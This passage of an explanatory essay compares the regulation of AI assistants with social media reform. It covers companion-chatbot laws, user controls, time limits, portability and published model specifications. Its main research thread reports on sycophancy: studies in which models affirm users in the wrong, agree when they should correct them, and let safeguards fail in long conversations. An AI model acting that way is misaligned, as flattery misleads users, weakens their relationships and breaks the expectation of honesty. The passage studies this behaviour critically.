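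| New York's AI companion law (2025) | Companion chatbots | Regular reminders that the companion is not human; a protocol for suicidal users |
| Washington's HB 2225 (2026) | Companion chatbots | Similar disclosures and protocols; limits on manipulative engagement techniques with minors |

The two laws on feeds restrict how posts are ranked. A company can comply by giving minors a chronological feed, but an assistant has no equivalent setting. The chatbot laws therefore mostly regulate what the product discloses and how it behaves in an emergency. A company could meet all of California's listed requirements and still choose between versions of a model based on how many users come back.

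Rules against manipulative engagement come closest to regulating the objective. Canada's bill, for example, would require companies to reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages attachment in a way that may lead users to withdraw from other people. Malay Mail reported in June that New York had passed a bill covering sycophancy towards minors. But to enforce such rules, a regulator would have to recognise the manipulation in private conversations, where a reply alone doesn't reveal what the company trained the model to do.

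Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, divide such measures into three kinds: limits on access and content, measures against unhealthy relationships, and ways to hold companies accountable. They find that Australia's code is strong on limits and accountability but could do more about relationships, while OpenAI's policies do the most about relationships but offer little accountability. They recommend combining all three and adding a general duty of care, an open-ended obligation to look after users' interests.

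### Should lawmakers reuse social media law?

*Generative AI as Digital Media*, a 2024 law journal article by Abiri, argues that generative AI is the next stage in a development that began with search engines and social media. All three rely on algorithms and large amounts of personal data, and a few global companies control them. They can trap people in echo chambers and bypass the local institutions that used to decide what was fit to publish. Abiri thinks laws that focus on measurable risks, such as the EU's AI Act, do too little to change business models that reward engagement over accuracy. He considers the Digital Services Act better suited to changing them.

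His proposals include more competition, a greater role for local communities in setting rules, and a duty for companies to use personal data in their users' interests, as a doctor or lawyer must. These carry over well to assistants because they concern a company's incentives rather than its posts. But his proposal to reform Section 230 would change little for assistants if the law never protected generated text. The EU's designation of ChatGPT only partly supports his preference for the Digital Services Act, because the designation depended on web search.

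The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, makes the opposite case. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* argues that lawmakers are repeating mistakes they made with social media, such as age checks for everyone, vague definitions of harm and talk of addiction. States were considering nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026. ITIF prefers parental controls and an optional signal from a child's device that tells apps the user is underage. It warns that a broad duty to prevent harm could lead companies to block useful information about mental health or sexuality. But it supports crisis protocols like California's, and it wants chatbots to label paid content as social media influencers must. ITIF therefore objects to particular social media rules more than to the idea of applying such rules to chatbots.

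Hinduja (2026) gives a different reason for caution in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*. Child-safety law has long focused on who is talking to a child, because the danger came from bullies and predators. No other person is present when a child uses an assistant, yet in a survey that Hinduja co-wrote, nearly half of teenagers who used conversational chatbots reported at least one harmful experience.

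This is a good argument against holding assistants to platform rules about strangers. It is a weaker argument against holding them to rules about design, because the plaintiffs in the Los Angeles trial also blamed the product rather than another user.

Hinduja mainly criticizes the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would ban minors from AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, but the full Senate had not yet voted on it when he wrote in August. The bill defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also meets either of two tests. A chatbot meets the first if it shows affection or if the user discloses emotions to it. It meets the second if it has a persistent identity and presents itself as a character or social being. Hinduja argues that a homework assistant could count as a companion as soon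 as a student mentions a bad day. He wants the law to cover only chatbots that meet both tests, and to consider what the company built and how it sold the product.

Narrowing the definition would protect ordinary uses, but it could also leave out products that become companions in practice. Hinduja gives the example of Adam Raine, a teenager who reportedly began using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it over several months before his death. ChatGPT's safeguards appear to have worked early in those conversations but failed later. Hinduja therefore also wants the law to require safety tests of long conversations, whatever the company calls its product.

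## Which other social media remedies have a counterpart in assistants?

Besides moderation and a new ranking, social media reformers have proposed unpersonalised feeds, more user control, surveys about what users value, time limits and easier ways to leave. Some of these are easier to carry out with assistants, while others are much less effective.

### An unpersonalised option

A chronological feed did not reduce polarisation in the Meta and X experiments, but it is a usable product with a rule that anyone can check. If an older post appears above a newer one, the platform has broken the rule.

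No similar rule exists for writing a reply. Even if an assistant ignores who is asking, its developer has trained it towards some objective, and without that training it would not reliably answer questions. Someone has to decide whether a good answer is blunt or gentle, and that decision affects every user.

The nearest option in an assistant is to turn off memory. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains that, by default, ChatGPT stores details users explicitly give it and draws on insights from their past chats. Users can disable both, but OpenAI doesn't say in its help pages how ChatGPT selects those insights.

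Turning memory off may make an assistant somewhat less sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 models with messages written to elicit agreement with an invented user. It measured how often each model supported a claim or self-assessment that it should have corrected. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised that rate by 6.97 percentage points.

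An earlier conversation had a similar effect even when it came from a different invented user, while a long analytical text slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. So personal facts are only part of the problem, and a chatty conversation could make a model more agreeable even with memory off. The messages were deliberately difficult, so the increase could be smaller in everyday use. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) also suggests that the effect of personalisation depends on the model's role.

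People can grow attached to an assistant that has no memory of earlier conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with a chatbot over three weeks. The software erased the history after each conversation, but participants still felt increasingly understood, especially those whose chatbot always took their side.

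### Feeds that follow written wishes

Feeds already have controls such as a "not interested" button. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, cite research showing that people rarely use them and that they often don't work. Their alternative lets a user write a request, which becomes another term in the ranking score:

score = usual score + ranking weight of the request × predicted match with the request

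To predict the match, the researchers had language models write requests and judge how well particular films suited them. They trained a faster model on 220,000 of these examples. This model can search the whole collection, so a request affects both which films the system considers and how it ranks them. In a study of 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, participants felt more in control and more satisfied, and engagement did not fall.

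The system can only return items that are already in its collection. When asked for "movies with a green ogre", it returned two Shrek films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. An assistant could instead write a new story about an ogre.

People also struggle to describe what they want. Someone who asks for a funny feed may not have considered how much sarcasm they can stand. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues asked 400 people to describe an ideal feed for the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about topics and borderline cases, while the others revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred their new feed to the one based on their first description, 29% preferred the old one and 23% were neutral. Those who revised alone were about evenly split.

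A description also goes out of date, and few people go back to a settings page to update it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension that asks people about their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts. The extension adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own recommendations. Fifteen people took part for ten days, some with a version that acted only when they initiated it.

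| | Extension that asked questions | Version that waited for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

There were too few participants for the exact percentages to mean much, but the difference in how often people changed their preferences is hard to dismiss. A control that users have to remember to use will probably help very few of them.

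### Personality settings and the choice of flattery

Users can already tell an assistant what they want in ordinary language, an option that researchers had to build for feeds. They can also save a request as a custom instruction that applies to every conversation. ChatGPT offers preset personalities as well.

Some people use these settings to reduce flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online discussions about ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that about 8% concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce it. One user had told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and gently correct factual errors. Others asked ChatGPT to write the instructions for them. However, the people in these discussions had already noticed the sycophancy, and other users may not have.

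For those who haven't, better controls may make little difference. People who tried sliders for a chatbot's personality in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) wanted to move several at once and asked for presets such as "business coach". These requests are about convenience and don't show whether people would choose an assistant that disagrees with them. Customising may even make users less critical. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) cites a finding that people who customised their AI felt more ownership of it and forgave its failures more readily.

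Ibrahim and colleagues tested the choice directly by having 500 Americans briefly discuss a personal situation with three versions of the same model, without saying how the versions differed. One affirmed the user's views, one challenged them and one stayed impartial. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the one that affirmed them. These participants were more likely than the others to say that version understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

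A setting would still help many of the other 45.4%, who preferred an impartial or challenging assistant. People might also choose differently if a label identified the flattering version. However, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) warns that what people say they want from AI may differ from what they prefer when they use it. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that style options alone are unlikely to be enough.

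Users may also fail to recognise the most harmful kind of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people view obsequiousness negatively and excitement positively, but see uncritical agreement as neither good nor bad. If so, complaints would lead developers to remove gushing compliments but leave the uncritical agreement.

### Asking users instead of counting clicks

A common proposal for improving feeds is to ask people what they value. A platform can ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answer for everyone else, and add the prediction to the ranking score. In Milli and colleagues' experiment on Twitter, feeds based on what people said they wanted contained less anger than the engagement-based feed. But people answer few surveys, and Barua and colleagues note that the answers are usually too sparse and too general to model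 one person's preferences.

Asking users for their opinions already has a rough counterpart in assistants, because preference training starts with people's judgments of replies. But if people approve of replies that harm them, asking more users won't solve the problem.

The best-known evidence that this happens is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which compared 11 models with people who answered the same requests for advice. On average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes from a Reddit forum where members had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

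Three experiments then tested how people react. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each participant received either support for their actions or disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
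|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Conversation about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

People who received support rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than people who received disapproval. After the real conversations, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

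Changing the tone from friendly to machine-like did not weaken the effect on people's judgment. A personality setting that only makes an assistant sound less friendly may therefore do little good.

These experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which could have made people more apologetic than a balanced answer would. The researchers had considered neutral replies, but found that people often took these as support.

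### Replications and contrary results

Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot. Those given the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives. In the three-week study of 1,364 people, participants also found conversations with the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than those with the neutral one. The finding that people approve of sycophantic replies therefore also holds in a fairer comparison.

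The harm looks different, though. By the end of the three-week study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70) and nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The study found no difference in intellectual humility. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did.

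That difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. They also chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Even so, a rating after each conversation would have favoured the chatbot that left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide contrary evidence. They examined three datasets of human judgments that developers can use for preference training, and checked whether people preferred the more agreeable of two replies.

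| Collection | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from paid workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, from visitors to a website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, from paid raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where the user was right. When users made unjustified moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This suggests developers can reduce the bias towards agreement by choosing different raters or asking them a different question.

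A weak preference can still matter. When two replies differed in agreeableness, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. In the earlier calculation, training with a small β turned a similar 60–40 split into near-certainty. Real replies differ in many other ways, so the actual effect could be much weaker.

Replacing the raters with software doesn't avoid the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. That model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge whose instructions played down those values.

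A developer could instead ask people weeks later about their relationships or whether they followed the advice. But someone who received 500 replies in a month can't say which one helped. Ibrahim and colleagues detected the fall in social satisfaction only by comparing randomly assigned groups. A developer could do the same by adding delayed surveys to its A/B tests, which would help it choose between versions but wouldn't score each reply.

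### Friction and time limits

Social media companies sometimes add friction, a small obstacle that gives people time to think. In 2020 Twitter began asking people whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it, and reported that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40% more often. An assistant has no direct equivalent because its replies don't normally spread from user to user.

Time limits carry over more easily, but their effect depends on their design. According to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024, TikTok's time-limit tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. When the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave people an app for setting their own limits on social media and similar apps, use fell by about 16% over twelve weeks. People who set their own limits have already decided to cut down, whereas anyone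 can dismiss a reminder like TikTok's.

OpenAI's reminders to take a break resemble TikTok's prompt more than a limit users set themselves. OpenAI has not published evidence that the reminders reduce use or help people. They may also be unwelcome when they interrupt useful work or someone describing a crisis.

New York's companion law requires a different reminder, that the companion is not human. Fraser and colleagues point out that users usually know this already and still find the conversations meaningful. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much.

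It is also unclear whether spending less time with an assistant would make people better off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the four outcomes the researchers had registered in advance: loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

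By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as holidays or the season, may have caused these changes. People who used ChatGPT longer each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

A later trial included people who used no chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire for social connection after one and two weeks, which could mean the chatbot encouraged them to seek company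 or left them wanting it.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, everyone who used a chatbot had the same schedule of twelve conversations, so the differences between groups came from how the chatbot replied. The sycophantic version did not reduce the time people spent with others. A time limit would reduce a user's exposure to flattery but wouldn't change the replies they still received. None of these trials tested a time limit, and three or four weeks may be too short for serious dependence to develop.

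### Leaving for another provider

Someone who leaves Facebook can download their photographs but can't take their friends with them. Data portability, the ability to move personal data to another service, therefore does little to help people leave a social media service unless they can still communicate with its users from the new one.

A user can switch assistants without anyone else having to switch, or use two at once. The stored information that Bogen worries about is mostly text, so people can move much of it. Anthropic has let people import memories from other assistants into Claude since 2025. Users can also ask their old assistant to summarize what it has stored about them and paste the summary into the new one.

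Portability should therefore work better for assistants than for feeds, but a download may omit what a company has inferred about the user, and it can't reproduce the manner of a model someone has grown fond of. People objected when OpenAI routed them away from GPT-4o, even though they still had the same account and data. Habit also keeps people from switching, particularly when an employer or a phone maker has chosen the assistant. A careless transfer could expose years of private conversations.

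Moving a profile to a new provider may also carry over some of the sycophancy. Profiles made models more likely to agree when they shouldn't, so the new assistant may start flattering the user as soon as it has read their history.

Easier switching gives companies a reason to please users, which doesn't always help them. Some people discussing ChatGPT's sycophancy looked for a more neutral assistant elsewhere. But if most people prefer an assistant that affirms them, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a company that makes its assistant more candid could lose more customers than it gains. Portability would help people who know what they want from an assistant but do little for those who don't notice the flattery.

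### Published specifications of behaviour

AI companies also publish specifications for their assistants, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution. These state the company's aims in plain language, so anyone can compare an assistant's answer with the company's standard. Classic feeds had no equivalent. Platforms have long published rules for what people may post, and X has published its ranking weights, but users can't tell from a weight of 5 on replies what X was trying to achieve.

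That comparison is useful only if somebody makes it and the model usually follows the document. OpenAI's tests show that its models still sometimes break the Model Spec, and outsiders have found gaps too. *SpecEval* (Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned more than 100 statements from developers' published guidelines into test prompts, ran them on 16 models from six developers, and had the developers' own models judge the replies. Compliance rates differed by up to 20%.

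Some failures come from the document itself. Jifan Zhang and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as fairness and commercial success. Leading models from different companies responded in substantially different ways to over 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely to break the Model Spec frequently on requests where they disagreed strongly with one another. The models judging compliance also often disagreed, partly because the Spec's wording allowed more than one reading.

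A company can use a vague specification to defend almost any reply, but it can't write a precise one that covers every situation. It can find unclear passages through testing and rewrite them, but it still has to train the model to follow the new version. The company can also weaken a promise it finds inconvenient, though readers can see the change if it publishes each version.

Current tests mostly cover single replies, so they are better for checking a promise about honesty than one about dependence. To check whether Claude keeps to its constitution's rule on reliance, an evaluator would have to follow users for months and ask them what they think of their reliance on it.
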